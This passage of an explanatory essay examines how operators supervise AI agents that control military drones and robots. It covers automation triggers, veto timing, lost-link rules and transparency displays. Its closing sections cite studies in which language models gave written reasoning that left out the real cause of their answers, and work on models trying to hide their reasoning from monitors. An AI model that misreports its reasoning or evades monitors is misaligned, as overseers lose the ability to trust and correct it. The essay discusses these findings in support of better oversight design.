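Operators can become less aware of where individual vehicles are even when the agent works well. In the experiments where automated path planning improved target detection, operators also seemed slightly less aware of where their robots were. That may be acceptable during a normal search, but it becomes a problem if the agent fails and the operator has to take over eight vehicles without knowing where they are.

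Failures are also harder to diagnose from one step away. Supervisors of people who operate automated systems can see them type and click, but can tell little from this about whether the work is going well. If results get worse, the cause may be the operator or the automation. Someone who oversees a supervisory agent has a similar problem, because a late report could mean that the vehicle, the radio link or the agent has failed.

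Still, an intermediary can improve an operator's understanding. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University placed a software proxy between people and an exploration robot to help them establish common ground. With the proxy, users made more accurate plans, repeated themselves less and better understood what the robot could do, according to Chen and colleagues. An agent built only to reduce the number of messages, rather than to improve communication, may have the opposite effect.

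### Swarms

Fan-out assumes that each machine needs its own share of the operator's time, but an operator can command a swarm as a group. Marking an area to search takes about as much effort for 5 drones as for 100, as long as software divides up the area. If the operator sets waypoints for each drone, the effort grows in proportion to the number of drones. It grows even faster if the operator has to coordinate an attack in which all the drones arrive together, because each drone's timing depends on the others'.

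The claim that one operator controlled 100 drones is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the operator did. If they drew a box on a map, the software did most of the controlling. A swarm can complete its mission while the operator has little idea what most of it is doing, so to show that one person can supervise a swarm, a trial would also need to report how often the operator had to step in, whether assistants helped, and how many faults the operator noticed.

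Ernst and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 papers on swarm interfaces, which found that displays adapted to the user and mission, along with more automation, seemed to help with workload and situation awareness. The analysis also recommended that operators avoid switching tasks often. Switching may be unavoidable, though, if members of the swarm run into different problems at once.

The difficulty of supervising a swarm also depends on more than the number of drones. Cummings and colleagues distinguish the number of parts in a system from the links between them and the variety of things they can do. Ten drones that fly fixed routes may be easier to supervise than five that react to one another, because a change to one of the five can alter what the others do.

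### The Pentagon's network of agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg and carried by NDTV that the department was building "an interoperable network of AI agents". He said the network would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgment central to every targeting decision.

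Researchers tested RoboLeader and the IMPACT agents with human operators in simulations and measured the results, but Stanley described a network still under construction and what it was meant to achieve. "Interoperable" suggests that the agents can exchange information, but the term doesn't specify whether some will supervise others or how many a commander will have to oversee. The agents may also do quite different work from RoboLeader, since an agent that sorts intelligence reports need not direct any vehicles.

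The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes how AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to check whether information about a target is true. Some targeting experts also told Bloomberg that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to review. Such checks could catch errors that a tired analyst would miss.

Comparisons between agents' reports work best when the agents' sources are independent. If three agents rely on the same outdated map, their agreement adds no evidence, but a commander who sees three agents confirm a target may feel much more certain. The network would have to show where each agent got its information and preserve that record as reports move up to the commander.

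### Agents that supervise other agents

Barnes and colleagues envisage a hierarchy in which local agents report to supervisory agents, which report to a human at the top. This hierarchy could in principle let one person oversee far more machines than in any of the experiments. RoboLeader had one layer of supervision. IMPACT had several agents, but they divided up planning and monitoring rather than forming a long chain of command.

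Those experiments are not enough to estimate how quickly errors would build up in a longer chain. Suppose each layer passes on 95% of the reports the operator needs. After three layers, the operator would get about 86% of them. The real figure could be higher if agents check one another's work, or lower if they tend to miss the same problems. An agent at the top might also turn a doubtful report from below into a confident recommendation.

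The meaning of span of control would also be unclear, because an operator may deal with only three supervisory agents yet be responsible for 60 vehicles. Three agents could be easy to manage on a quiet day. If all three send urgent proposals at once, the operator again faces simultaneous demands, which fan-out could not handle, and each proposal may now affect 20 vehicles.

Researchers could test some of this by giving operators the same mission and vehicles, varying the number of layers of agents, introducing a fault in one vehicle, and measuring how long operators take to notice it and find the cause. A fault in a supervisory agent would be harder to notice, because its subordinates might keep following its orders correctly and every vehicle would appear to be working as planned.

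## How authority to decide is divided between operator and agent

An operator responsible for 60 vehicles can't make every decision about them, so somebody has to settle in advance which decisions the agent may make and how that can change during a mission. Researchers distinguish three arrangements by who triggers the change. In an adaptive system, the software triggers it under rules the operator accepted before the mission. In an adjustable system, which some researchers confusingly call "adaptable", the operator triggers it during the mission. In a mixed-initiative system, either may trigger it.

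Suppose an operator has to identify every object a drone finds. An adaptive system starts identifying objects when the operator falls behind, and returns the job when the workload drops. In an adjustable system, the operator has to turn this help on. With mixed initiative, the agent might offer to take over and the operator might decline, or the operator might hand over the job and the agent might return the images it can't interpret.

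Barnes and colleagues describe the rules of an adaptive system as a contract that sets out whose decision takes precedence. The operator exercises authority when agreeing to the contract but may have no say at the moment the software takes over.

### When the software should take over

An adaptive system needs a trigger. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes several. The simplest is an event. For example, the start of an attack manoeuvre could switch on all of an aircraft's defences. Planners can tie such a trigger to their tactics, but it covers only events they foresaw and doesn't depend on how the operator is coping. A trigger can instead be based on the operator's performance, but that takes tens of seconds to many minutes to measure, and a fight may be over by then. Physiological signs such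 as heart rate change faster, but as of 2007 nobody had reliably shown that the sensors suited rugged field use.

Performance triggers have worked in the laboratory. In one simulation, participants identified a drone's targets, rerouted a ground robot, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, they did everything by hand. In a second, software took over identifying the targets regardless of how well they were doing. In a third, it took over only if they were noticing fewer than half of the changes on the map. Once the software had taken over, participants noticed more changes than in the manual condition, and they noticed the most when the takeover had depended on their performance. They also rated their workload lower in both software conditions.

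Automating one task therefore improved performance on another, an effect that barely appeared in the first RoboLeader experiment. Identifying targets probably took more of the operator's attention than the few route changes RoboLeader handled.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled studies of industrially relevant work and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Trust was healthier when people could see why the system had adapted and could quickly override it. Johnson also warns that adaptation triggered by performance can erode trust and narrow people's attention if the switching is opaque or badly timed.

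Adaptive systems take over tasks by themselves, and may do so when the operator doesn't expect it. Adjustable systems let the operator decide what to hand over, which causes fewer surprises but gives the operator another task. Operators are least able to ask for help when they are overloaded, which is also when they most need it. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) notes that having to decide what to hand over can be intrusive for pilots who are already overtaxed.

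Parasuraman and colleagues suggest a compromise for early systems. When the software detects that the operator may need help, it either asks permission to take over or announces that it will unless the operator objects. They would let it respond without permission only when the crew's safety is at stake.

### How a play works

Designers often build adjustable systems using plays, which are plans they prepare in advance and the operator calls by name, much as a team captain calls a rehearsed move. For example, the operator of a base's drones and ground robots might have a play called "inspect", which would work roughly as follows.

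1. Before the mission, designers and commanders define the play: what counts as an inspection, which types of vehicle may carry it out and what they must avoid.
2. When an alarm sounds at the north gate, the operator calls "inspect" and selects the gate. They may add conditions, such as a deadline or a particular drone.
3. The agent fills in everything the operator left open. It finds vehicles that are free and have enough fuel, then works out their routes.
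4. The operator looks at the resulting plan and approves it, changes it or cancels it.
5. The vehicles carry out the plan. The agent watches for delays and breakdowns, and the operator can still stop the play.

The operator decides what to do and when, which takes a few seconds. The agent then makes dozens of smaller decisions that would have taken the operator minutes. The operator can choose how much to delegate each time. For example, they can require a ground robot if they know a gate is under fire, or leave the choice to the agent if they have no preference.

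But part of the decision now belongs to whoever wrote the play. If they assumed the road to the gate would always be free of civilians, every operator who calls the play makes the same assumption, perhaps without knowing it. Plays also cover only the situations their designers thought of. In a new situation, an operator may call the closest play even though it fits badly, because building a plan from scratch takes too long.

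Parasuraman and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that delegating in this way helps operators supervise several vehicles, but they say researchers still had to find out whether it also helps under high workload and stress.

### Approval, veto and monitoring

Designers have to decide what the agent may do without an answer from the operator, however control passes between them. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves. At level 6, it tells the human what it will do early enough for the human to stop it. At level 7, it does the whole job and reports afterwards. An arrangement in which the operator monitors the agent and can stop it falls between levels 6 and 7, because the agent acts without announcing each action but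 the operator can still step in.

The practical difference is what happens if the operator does nothing. The agent doesn't act under approval, but it does under a timed veto or monitoring. Under monitoring, the operator may not even know there was something to decide.

THAAD, a US system that intercepts ballistic missiles, requires operator approval. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, it automates much of gathering information, analysing it and choosing a response, but leaves the human in control of carrying out the response. Barnes and colleagues describe a timed veto for incoming missiles, in which the defences engage automatically at a critical time limit unless the operator overrides the system first. A timed veto suits cases like this, where doing nothing is usually the worse mistake, but the agent should wait for approval where a wrong action would do more harm.

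A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. Suppose an agent must act within 20 seconds of raising an alert. The operator needs 12 seconds to understand the alert and 5 to decide, which leaves 3 seconds. If the radio link adds 2 seconds in each direction, the process takes 21 seconds and the veto arrives too late.

Now suppose the link is instant but a second alert arrives at the same moment. Judging both takes 34 seconds. An operator who judges one has 3 seconds left for the other, which is too little even to understand it. If the operator splits the time equally, each alert gets 10 seconds, so they understand neither. They could still press the veto button twice without reading anything, but they no longer control both decisions in any useful sense.

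If the operator had to approve each action, the same overload would stop the agent from acting on the second alert. That may cost lives if the alert was real, but at least the agent would take only actions that someone had judged. Monitoring demands more of the operator than a veto does, because the operator must also notice what the agent is about to do. If noticing takes 4 seconds, a single event takes 21 seconds, which is already too long.

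An operator who receives several alerts close together may not have time to decide on them all. Designers can deal with this by warning the operator earlier, spacing out the alerts or bringing in a second operator. They could also have the system estimate how long the pending decisions will take, and switch to a safer default when that exceeds the time left. A test with one alert at a time would not reveal the problem.

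Even an operator with enough time may approve a recommendation without actually making the decision. In another simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues describe, people picked the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. Some got a list of possible pairings with distances and similar facts. For others, the software ranked the pairings, offered the best three or recommended one. Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply among people who got any kind of recommendation, but not among those who got only the list. This is an example of automation bias. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore favour extensive automation for gathering and analysing information, but only moderate automation for decisions unless the software is perfectly reliable.

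Officials often describe these arrangements as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a guide from a British military ethics site, says these labels can mislead because the loop may be a strategic decision or a single action, and a person's involvement can change during an operation. The phrase also misleads people about the rules. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) recalls many officials assuring audiences that Pentagon policy always keeps a human in the loop, but says this has never been the policy.

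DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should replace "human in the loop" with "meaningful human control." But the older phrase is part of White House nuclear policy, which bars agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer phrase still has no agreed definition, and Tsamados and colleagues note that protocols based on it don't specify how well an operator must understand the system. Stating how many seconds an operator has, and how many they need, would be more informative than either phrase.

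### When communications fail

Approval, veto and monitoring all depend on a working link between the operator and the agent. If the link fails when the agent needs approval, the agent waits for an answer that cannot come. If the agent may act unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time, a simple agent would treat the silence as consent and act. Designers can prevent this by having the operator's station send a regular signal, so that the agent can tell a silent operator from a dead link.

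The agent then needs instructions for continuing alone. It has four main options.

| What the agent does | Why a commander might choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its position | The operator knows where to find it | It may run out of fuel, block a road or become an easy target |
| Returns to base | The vehicle may survive | It abandons its task, may cross the same jamming again and could lead the enemy to the base |
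| Continues an approved task | The mission goes ahead | The approval may be out of date, for instance because friendly troops have moved into the area |
| Acts within preset limits | It can respond to new events | Nobody can correct it if the limits don't fit the situation |

A drone that loses contact with its operator while mapping a river can probably continue, because an outdated approval does little harm. If it is about to drop a bomb, an outdated approval could kill people who arrived after the operator last looked. This is why the Pentagon's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets while out of contact. Designers can also combine the options. An agent might break off at once if it is armed, and otherwise continue for five minutes in case the link recovers, then go home.

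If the operator loses contact with a supervisory agent that can still reach its vehicles, the whole fleet continues under software control alone. A lost-link rule for each vehicle would never take effect, because the vehicles' own links to the agent still work. The agent therefore needs its own lost-link rule and has to send the resulting orders to the vehicles.

Reconnecting can also be dangerous. The operator's map shows where things were when the link failed, and the agent may have changed the plan since. New orders based on the old map could undo a sensible detour. The agent should probably report what it has done before it accepts routine orders, but an order to stop should always take effect immediately.

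### Supervision or collaboration

So far the operator has been a supervisor who sets goals, watches and steps in when needed. Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision alone is the wrong model for AI systems built on foundation models, which are trained on vast datasets to perform many tasks. They propose that humans and software exercise control together, as a team whose members can change roles during the work.

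They first argue that people who mostly watch any automated system fall out of the loop and also get out of practice, so they intervene badly when something goes wrong. Organisations then respond by automating more, which gives people even less practice. The US Patriot missile system has fired on friendly forces, and an Army investigation found that its operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. Designers also fix the division of tasks beforehand, and unforeseen events can make that division unsuitable.

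According to Tsamados and colleagues, foundation models make this harder because they process more data than a person can follow and cannot reliably detect when a task is beyond them. Their behaviour also varies, so an operator has no clear idea of what is normal and may not notice when something is abnormal. Yet they depend on people to give them instructions and check their answers. Tsamados and colleagues call stepping in to correct a fault "negative control", and contrast it with "positive control", in which a person helps shape the system's behaviour throughout.

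A team of operators and agents needs a shared understanding of its tasks and of each member's limits. Members also have to tell each other when their condition changes and stick to agreed actions that others depend on. As they work together, they should develop conventions that make everyone easier to predict.

The same properties of foundation models also hinder teaming. An operator can't easily share an understanding of the task with opaque, unpredictable software, and Tsamados and colleagues concede that this shared understanding is probably the hardest requirement to meet. They also concede that the evidence is thin. A review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams found that researchers had mostly used laboratory simulations, and research on teaming has concentrated on performance rather than control. Tsamados and colleagues add that supervision may again become the main approach if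 developers turn to more predictable kinds of AI.

One base-defence experiment supports giving the agent a role of its own. Twenty-four participants worked with a teammate, either a person or software, to control several simulated vehicles in four half-hour trials. Two trials used an operator-driven arrangement, a form of supervisory control, and in the other two the teammates divided the work by role. Each arrangement had an easier and a harder mission. Teams did better on every measure of performance when they divided the work by role, and participants had a lower workload.

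Teams with a software teammate performed as well as those with a human one, but the all-human teams communicated more, and participants rated human teammates higher for trust and reliability. The equal performance is a good reason to give an agent ongoing responsibilities instead of having the operator assign each task. It is weaker evidence about who should prevail when the two disagree, because a team can perform well even if its human member controls little.

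Fixed roles can also have disadvantages. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) compared functional teams, whose members specialise in one kind of task, with divisional teams, whose members each handle a mixture. The functional teams performed better overall, but the divisional teams coped better when tasks arrived unpredictably. Tasks often arrive unpredictably in combat, so an agent that keeps strictly to its role may perform well on a routine patrol but leave its operator overloaded during an ambush.

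### The case for one person in charge

Barnes and colleagues take the opposing view, that the agent should always be the operator's subordinate. A clear hierarchy allows for the uncertainty of combat and settles disagreements quickly. With 20 seconds to act, an operator and an agent have no time to negotiate over which of them understands the situation better.

Responsibility is the other main reason. If an attack kills civilians, investigators need to identify a person who had the authority to prevent it. Tsamados and colleagues accept that some decisions need a morally accountable party and that software cannot be one.

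The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Barnes and colleagues let the agent act first when circumstances demand it, but keep authority with the operator. An operator and agent can therefore work as a team while the operator has the final say. However, having that authority does not ensure that the operator can exercise it. The operator with two alerts and 20 seconds is formally in charge of both decisions, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the second.

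Much of the responsibility may lie with people who made their decisions long before the system is used. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay by researchers at the US National Defense University, argues that as a system becomes more autonomous, human influence shifts to its design and authorisation. Authority then spreads across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say who caused an outcome.

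Designers and commanders who make decisions in advance can take weeks, consult lawyers and run tests, while an operator has seconds. But they cannot know who will be in the street when the system is used, and the operator who can see the street may have no decision left to make. The contract behind an adaptive system has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

In the second part of the essay, Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation, along with auditable logs of decisions. The system's autonomy would vary with the risk, with more human involvement when the stakes are high and more freedom for the agent when time is short. The essay gives no rule for situations where the stakes are high and time is short, such as an apparent incoming missile that might be an airliner, which requires careful judgment but leaves almost no time for it.

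Annett and Giordano also write that the Pentagon's directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. That is true only in the broad sense that people design, authorise and monitor the systems, because the directive allows weapons that select their own targets. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that someone would always be accountable, but he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Both statements can be true only if "accountable" includes people who were not involved when the system acted.

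### Handing control back

Any agent that takes over a task needs a way to return it to the operator. Vogl and colleagues recommend that the system give the pilot ample warning and clearly signal when and why control is passing to them. This is sensible, but software often gives up control because something unexpected has happened, which may leave no time for a warning. The crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, could not work out what was wrong when their automated systems failed and they had to take over.

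A pilot takes back control of one aircraft, whereas the operator of a supervisory agent might take back control of eight vehicles at once, each with its own position, task and problems. How much warning that operator needs is unknown. Returning the vehicles one at a time, most urgent first, may be better, but the agent that chooses the order might itself have failed.

It is also unclear who should judge whether the operator is ready. An agent that waits for proof of readiness could withhold control from someone who urgently needs it, while one that hands over control on request could leave eight vehicles with a person who has misunderstood the situation. Putting the vehicles into a safe state during the handover would allow more time, but a safe state doesn't always exist. A ground robot can usually stop, though under fire that may be the most dangerous thing it can do, and an aircraft has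 to keep flying.

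## What an agent must show its operator

An operator can take back control of eight vehicles, or sensibly approve a plan for one, only if they know what the agent is doing and why. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is a guide to what the agent should show them. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sort this information into three levels. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasons, including constraints such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 is what it predicts will happen.

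The levels mirror Endsley's three steps of perceiving, understanding and projecting. Endsley used these steps to describe what people know about their surroundings, and Chen and colleagues applied them to what people know about an agent. An operator can have the first kind of knowledge without the second, for example by knowing where every boat in a harbour is but not what the agent is about to do about one of them.

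The model also draws on work by John Lee and Katrina See, who argued in 2004 that trust in an automated system depends on its purpose, process and performance. An uncrewed vehicle's purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process is how it does so, such as whether it identifies threats or only watches an area. Its performance is how well it does this in different places, so the operator should know if it is unreliable on some terrain. Lee later proposed that displays show all three, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator.

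Unlike Endsley's steps, the SAT levels can be used separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that showing only the plan and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short. But operators who don't see the agent's reasons may miss more of its mistakes, as in the first convoy experiment.

### A boat near the base

Suppose that at 18:40, just after dark, a coastal radar picks up an unidentified boat heading for a naval base. Drone 1 is 3 km from the boat and Drone 2 is 8 km away. The agent proposes sending Drone 2, and the agent's display shows the following:

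| Part of the display | What the operator sees | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: plan | Drone 2 flies to the boat by the northern route, then follows and films it | Whether Drone 2 has something more important to do |
| Level 2: reasons | Drone 1 is nearer but has no night camera. The northern route adds 2 km but avoids the airfield's approach path | Whether the airfield is in use tonight |
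| Level 3: projected outcome | Drone 2 arrives at 18:45 and has a 78% chance of keeping the boat in sight for 20 minutes | Whether 18:45 is soon enough |
| Uncertainty | The latest fog report dates from 15:40. The agent assumes a 1 in 5 chance of fog | Whether there is fog now |

The drone's 78% chance of keeping the boat in sight is an average of two very different cases, 90% in clear air and 30% in fog. The chance of fog is 1 in 5, so the overall figure is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

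The last row of the table is useful because it points to the one input the operator can check better than the agent can. An operator who looks out of the window and sees fog knows the chance is really 30%, and can send a patrol boat instead. The operator would have no particular reason to look if the agent showed only "78%".

### Where uncertainty belongs

Chen and colleagues originally put uncertainty in level 3, because predictions depend on factors that nobody knows exactly. In an early study of a small robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, the display therefore added projections and uncertainty together. People trusted the robot less with these additions than when the display showed only its plan and reasons. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) explains that the study couldn't separate the effects of the two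 additions.

Later experiments tested the effect of showing uncertainty separately. Showing it improved decisions in a base-defence task but did not further help people monitoring the robot. The two tasks were very different. Participants in the base-defence task had two minutes to compare two plans, while the robot's display was meant for soldiers who might come under fire at any moment.

Uncertainty applies to levels 1 and 2 as well as level 3. In the boat example, the agent could be wrong about the present, because the radar contact might be a floating container. It could also be wrong about the airfield, which is one of its reasons. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, by Holder, Huang and colleagues, describes a version of the model for a cybersecurity assistant. The assistant's designers listed the information it needed and produced at all three levels,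 and identified the uncertainties in that information.

Other items are hard to assign to a single level. The 2014 report lists an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. This overlap matters little if designers use the levels as a checklist, but it makes experiments harder to compare, because two displays labelled "level 3" may show different information.

### Text, maps and graphs

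Text is the best way to give a specific reason, such as "Drone 1 has no night camera", but it is slow to read and, if too short, easy to misunderstand. In the first convoy experiment, some operators saw the agent's reason and the age of its information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". They did about as badly as operators who saw no reasons. The researchers suspect that the time was ambiguous. "1 hour" could mean the age of the report or how long the fog will last. A clock time, such as "fog reported at 15:40", would avoid this.

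Maps work well for showing routes and places. One prototype draws a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the route. If a drone loses contact, the map can show where this happened, where the drone was heading and where its lost-link rule will take it.

A map can also show some of the agent's reasons. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which a vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner, and fainter if it lacks the right equipment. Drone 1 would appear large but faint, so the operator could see why the agent passed over the nearer drone. However, operators have to learn what the icons mean, and this varies between displays. In an experimental version of the IMPACT base-defence display, a large icon meant a fast vehicle and a faint one meant that its capabilities or arrival time were uncertain. An operator who switched between the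 two displays could easily misread a faint icon.

Graphs make plans easier to compare. The first experimental display based on IMPACT used pie charts to show how much weight the agent gave to factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The charts for the two plans were one above the other, so people had to compare them feature by feature. The next version put both plans on the same four scales, for time, coverage, fuel and general capability. A plan that did better on a scale appeared higher up, and the scales the agent weighted most heavily were wider and further to the left. A hollow circle marked an uncertain value, and yellow text beside it gave the cause of the uncertainty.

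A graph like this makes trade-offs easy to see, but only between the plans and measures it includes. If the agent never considered using a patrol boat, the graph won't show that option. Some designs let the operator change the trade-off. Cha and colleagues describe a robot route planner in which users mix red for "quickly", green for "stealthily" and blue for "safely", like paint on a palette. Users preferred it to three other designs, though people don't always make better decisions with the display they like best.

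Uncertainty is the hardest thing to display, because people misread probabilities. Raising the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks like a small change, but it cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare numbers, and training for operators who will see extreme values. In one experiment, people judged whether an icon was hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove), and the icon was blurrier when its identity was less certain. They did better with the blurred icons alone than when a numerical probability was added.

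Designers can also colour each input by its reliability, such as green for a fresh weather report and red for an old one. That would suit the fog report near the base. But combining too much in one symbol causes problems. One experimental icon showed five kinds of evidence about risk, in more combinations than people could easily remember, and some looked nearly identical.

The wording of a probability can also affect the operator's decision. Chen and colleagues advise showing the chance of success in military displays, because people take bigger risks when the same choice is described in terms of losses. Following this advice, the display would show a 78% chance of keeping the boat in sight rather than a 22% chance of losing it. But neither wording is neutral, so whoever designs the display has some influence over decisions that are supposed to be the operator's.

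### When several agents report at once

Suppose one agent reports the boat, another an alarm at the north gate and a third a drone with a failing battery, all within a few seconds. If the operator needs 4 seconds to read a plan, 8 for the reasons and 6 for the projected outcome, one full report takes 18 seconds and all three take 54. Leaving out the reasons cuts the total to 30 seconds but removes the information most likely to expose a bad plan.

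It would probably be better to rank the reports by how soon each needs an answer and how much harm a mistake could do. The failing battery may need only one line if the drone is already on its way home. The ranking software then has a lot of influence, because an operator under pressure may never reach the third report.

Separate reports can also conflict. The agent watching the gate may propose Drone 2 as well. Each display would be correct by itself, but the drone can't be in both places. Chen and colleagues suggest a shared timeline with a row for each vehicle to show when vehicles are free. This timeline would also make the conflict visible.

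Designers could convey some information through sound instead of on screen. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) notes that most work on transparency has relied on fixed visual displays, and suggests adding speech so that an operator could ask why an action is prohibited without leaving the map. Speech would help less with three simultaneous reports, since few people can follow three voices at once.

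### What the operator can learn before the mission

Barber and colleagues propose spreading the information over four phases: training, a briefing before the mission, the mission itself and a review afterwards. In training, operators learn what the agent is for and roughly how it works. The briefing covers how the agent will handle the coming task and local conditions, so the display needs to show only what is new or surprising during the mission. In the review, operators can go back over decisions that puzzled them and correct their understanding of the agent.

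Before the night shift at the naval base, for example, the operator might learn that the agent sends only drones with night cameras after dark and always avoids the airfield's approach path. When the boat appears, the display can leave out both reasons and highlight the old fog report.

Barber and colleagues worked on a system that recommends ways to stop small hostile drones. It ranked the options but did not explain why an option was unavailable. It could also act by itself under certain conditions, which confused operators who didn't know what the conditions were. A briefing could explain what makes an option unavailable and when the system acts by itself, because those rules exist before any drone appears.

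Briefings work less well for information that changes. A briefing at 17:00, for example, could not have warned an operator that a fog report would be out of date at 18:40. People also forget what they were told, and an operator who remembers a rule that has since changed may be more confident and more mistaken than one who remembers nothing. Displays may therefore need to repeat a reason the operator already knows when it determines an unusual decision.

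To find out which phases matter, Barber and colleagues proposed an experiment with six groups. One would get the extra information in all four phases, one would get it in none, and each of the other four would miss a different phase. Even the group with none would need some information about the task to do it. The 2022 paper presents only the plan, so it gives no evidence that a briefing can replace an explanation during the mission.

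### What the agent must know about the operator

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the SAT model to include bidirectional transparency, in which the agent also has the information it needs about the operator. The human and the agent share their goals, reasons and projections, and both have information on who is responsible for each task. They keep sharing this information throughout the mission, since a new obstacle can change the agent's projections, then its reasons and then the plan.

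In the boat example, the agent would need to know at least these things about the operator:

- Their task. The operator has promised Drone 2 to a convoy that leaves at 19:00, but the plan would keep it over the boat until 19:05.
- Their workload. The operator is dealing with the alarm at the gate and can't watch another video feed.
- Their constraints. The commander has just banned flights over the fishing harbour, which lies under the northern route.

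Any of these could make a good plan bad, and none of them appear in the agent's radar and fuel data. The operator could enter them with buttons, a priority slider or a chat box. The 2018 paper warned that a chat box would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could read ordinary language well. Language models have since made such an agent much easier to build, though an agent that reads a sentence correctly may still misjudge what it means for the plan.

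Showing the operator what a plan is based on helps the operator tell the agent what has changed. If the agent lists the three constraints behind a plan, an operator who has read a new intelligence report can see that one no longer applies and tell the agent to ignore it. Without the list, the operator would not know that the agent was still using that constraint.

But a busy operator may have no time to tell the agent any of this. The agent can instead infer the operator's situation from their actions, but it can get this wrong. In a later study, the infantry robot sometimes misread its squad's behaviour. For instance, when soldiers got down to crawl under an obstacle, it reacted as if they were taking cover from enemy fire. The robot's display included its interpretation of the squad's behaviour, so a person could in principle spot the mistake.

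In the 2018 model, the human can step in and change the agent's decision process, while the agent can only offer information that may influence the human. This fits the Army's view of the agent as a subordinate. It also means that an agent with a good reason to object needs a way to get the operator's attention, which again raises the problem of overload.

Holder and colleagues note that far fewer studies have examined how information passes from human to agent. Disagreements are one neglected case. If the operator rejects Drone 2 because of the convoy and the agent records only the rejection, it may wrongly learn to avoid Drone 2, or the northern route, the next time a boat appears.

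### A stated reason and the real cause

Level 2 is meant to show why the agent chose a plan. With some software, designers can ensure that it does. The system for countering small drones, for example, scores each option on factors such as threat level and time, then ranks the options by their weighted scores. A display can take those scores and weights directly from the calculation. If it simplifies them, an engineer can check the simplified version against the original values.

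The experiments based on IMPACT used a simulated agent that researchers could set to show more or less information. Such experiments can measure whether people make good use of the reasons an agent gives, but they can't establish whether a real agent's stated reasons are its true ones.

An agent built on a language model produces its explanation as text, in the same way as its other output, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the computation behind its choice. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out the hint that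 caused it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. The answer was correct and the school method would have worked, but the model hadn't used it.

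Written reasoning still has some value. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer afterwards from reasoning that the model needs to reach it. On tasks hard enough to require the second kind, models had trouble hiding what they were doing from software that read their reasoning. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be more reliable for a long route calculation than for a quick choice between two drones. These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact rates may not hold for agents fielded in 2026.

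Training can also make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, whether or not it is accurate.

For level 2, an operator should therefore treat a language model's reason as a claim to check, not as a record of the decision. The claim can still be useful, because if Drone 1 has no night camera, it is a poor choice after dark whatever led the model to reject it. The bigger danger is that the explanation leaves out a cause. The model might have picked Drone 2 because an old message in its files recommended it, and then given the camera as the reason. On the next clear afternoon, it might pick Drone 2 again and give a different, equally plausible reason.

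Testers can look for the causes of an agent's choice by changing one input at a time. If the agent's stated reason for choosing Drone 2 is its night camera, they can change the input so that Drone 1 has the same camera and run the planner again. Drone 1 is closer, so the plan should change unless something else favours Drone 2. Testers would need to repeat the test because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Operators have no time for this during a mission. Another safeguard is to have conventional software choose the drone and use the language model only to describe the result. The description can then at least be compared with the software's calculation.

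### Unsettled design questions

Designers still don't know how much an agent should show. Barber and colleagues would let operators adjust the amount of detail, which the SAT levels make fairly easy. This accommodates differences between people, but they acknowledge that it could worsen misplaced trust. Someone who trusts the agent too much is likely to turn off its reasons and then miss evidence that might have corrected that trust. A minimum that operators can't switch off, such as a warning about old inputs, might help, though each addition takes up some of the attention the setting was meant to save.

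It is also unclear when the agent should volunteer information and when it should wait to be asked. Holder and colleagues note that agents are worse than people at recognising that someone needs information they haven't asked for. Waiting keeps the screen uncluttered, but the operator near the naval base wouldn't have thought to ask how old the fog report was.

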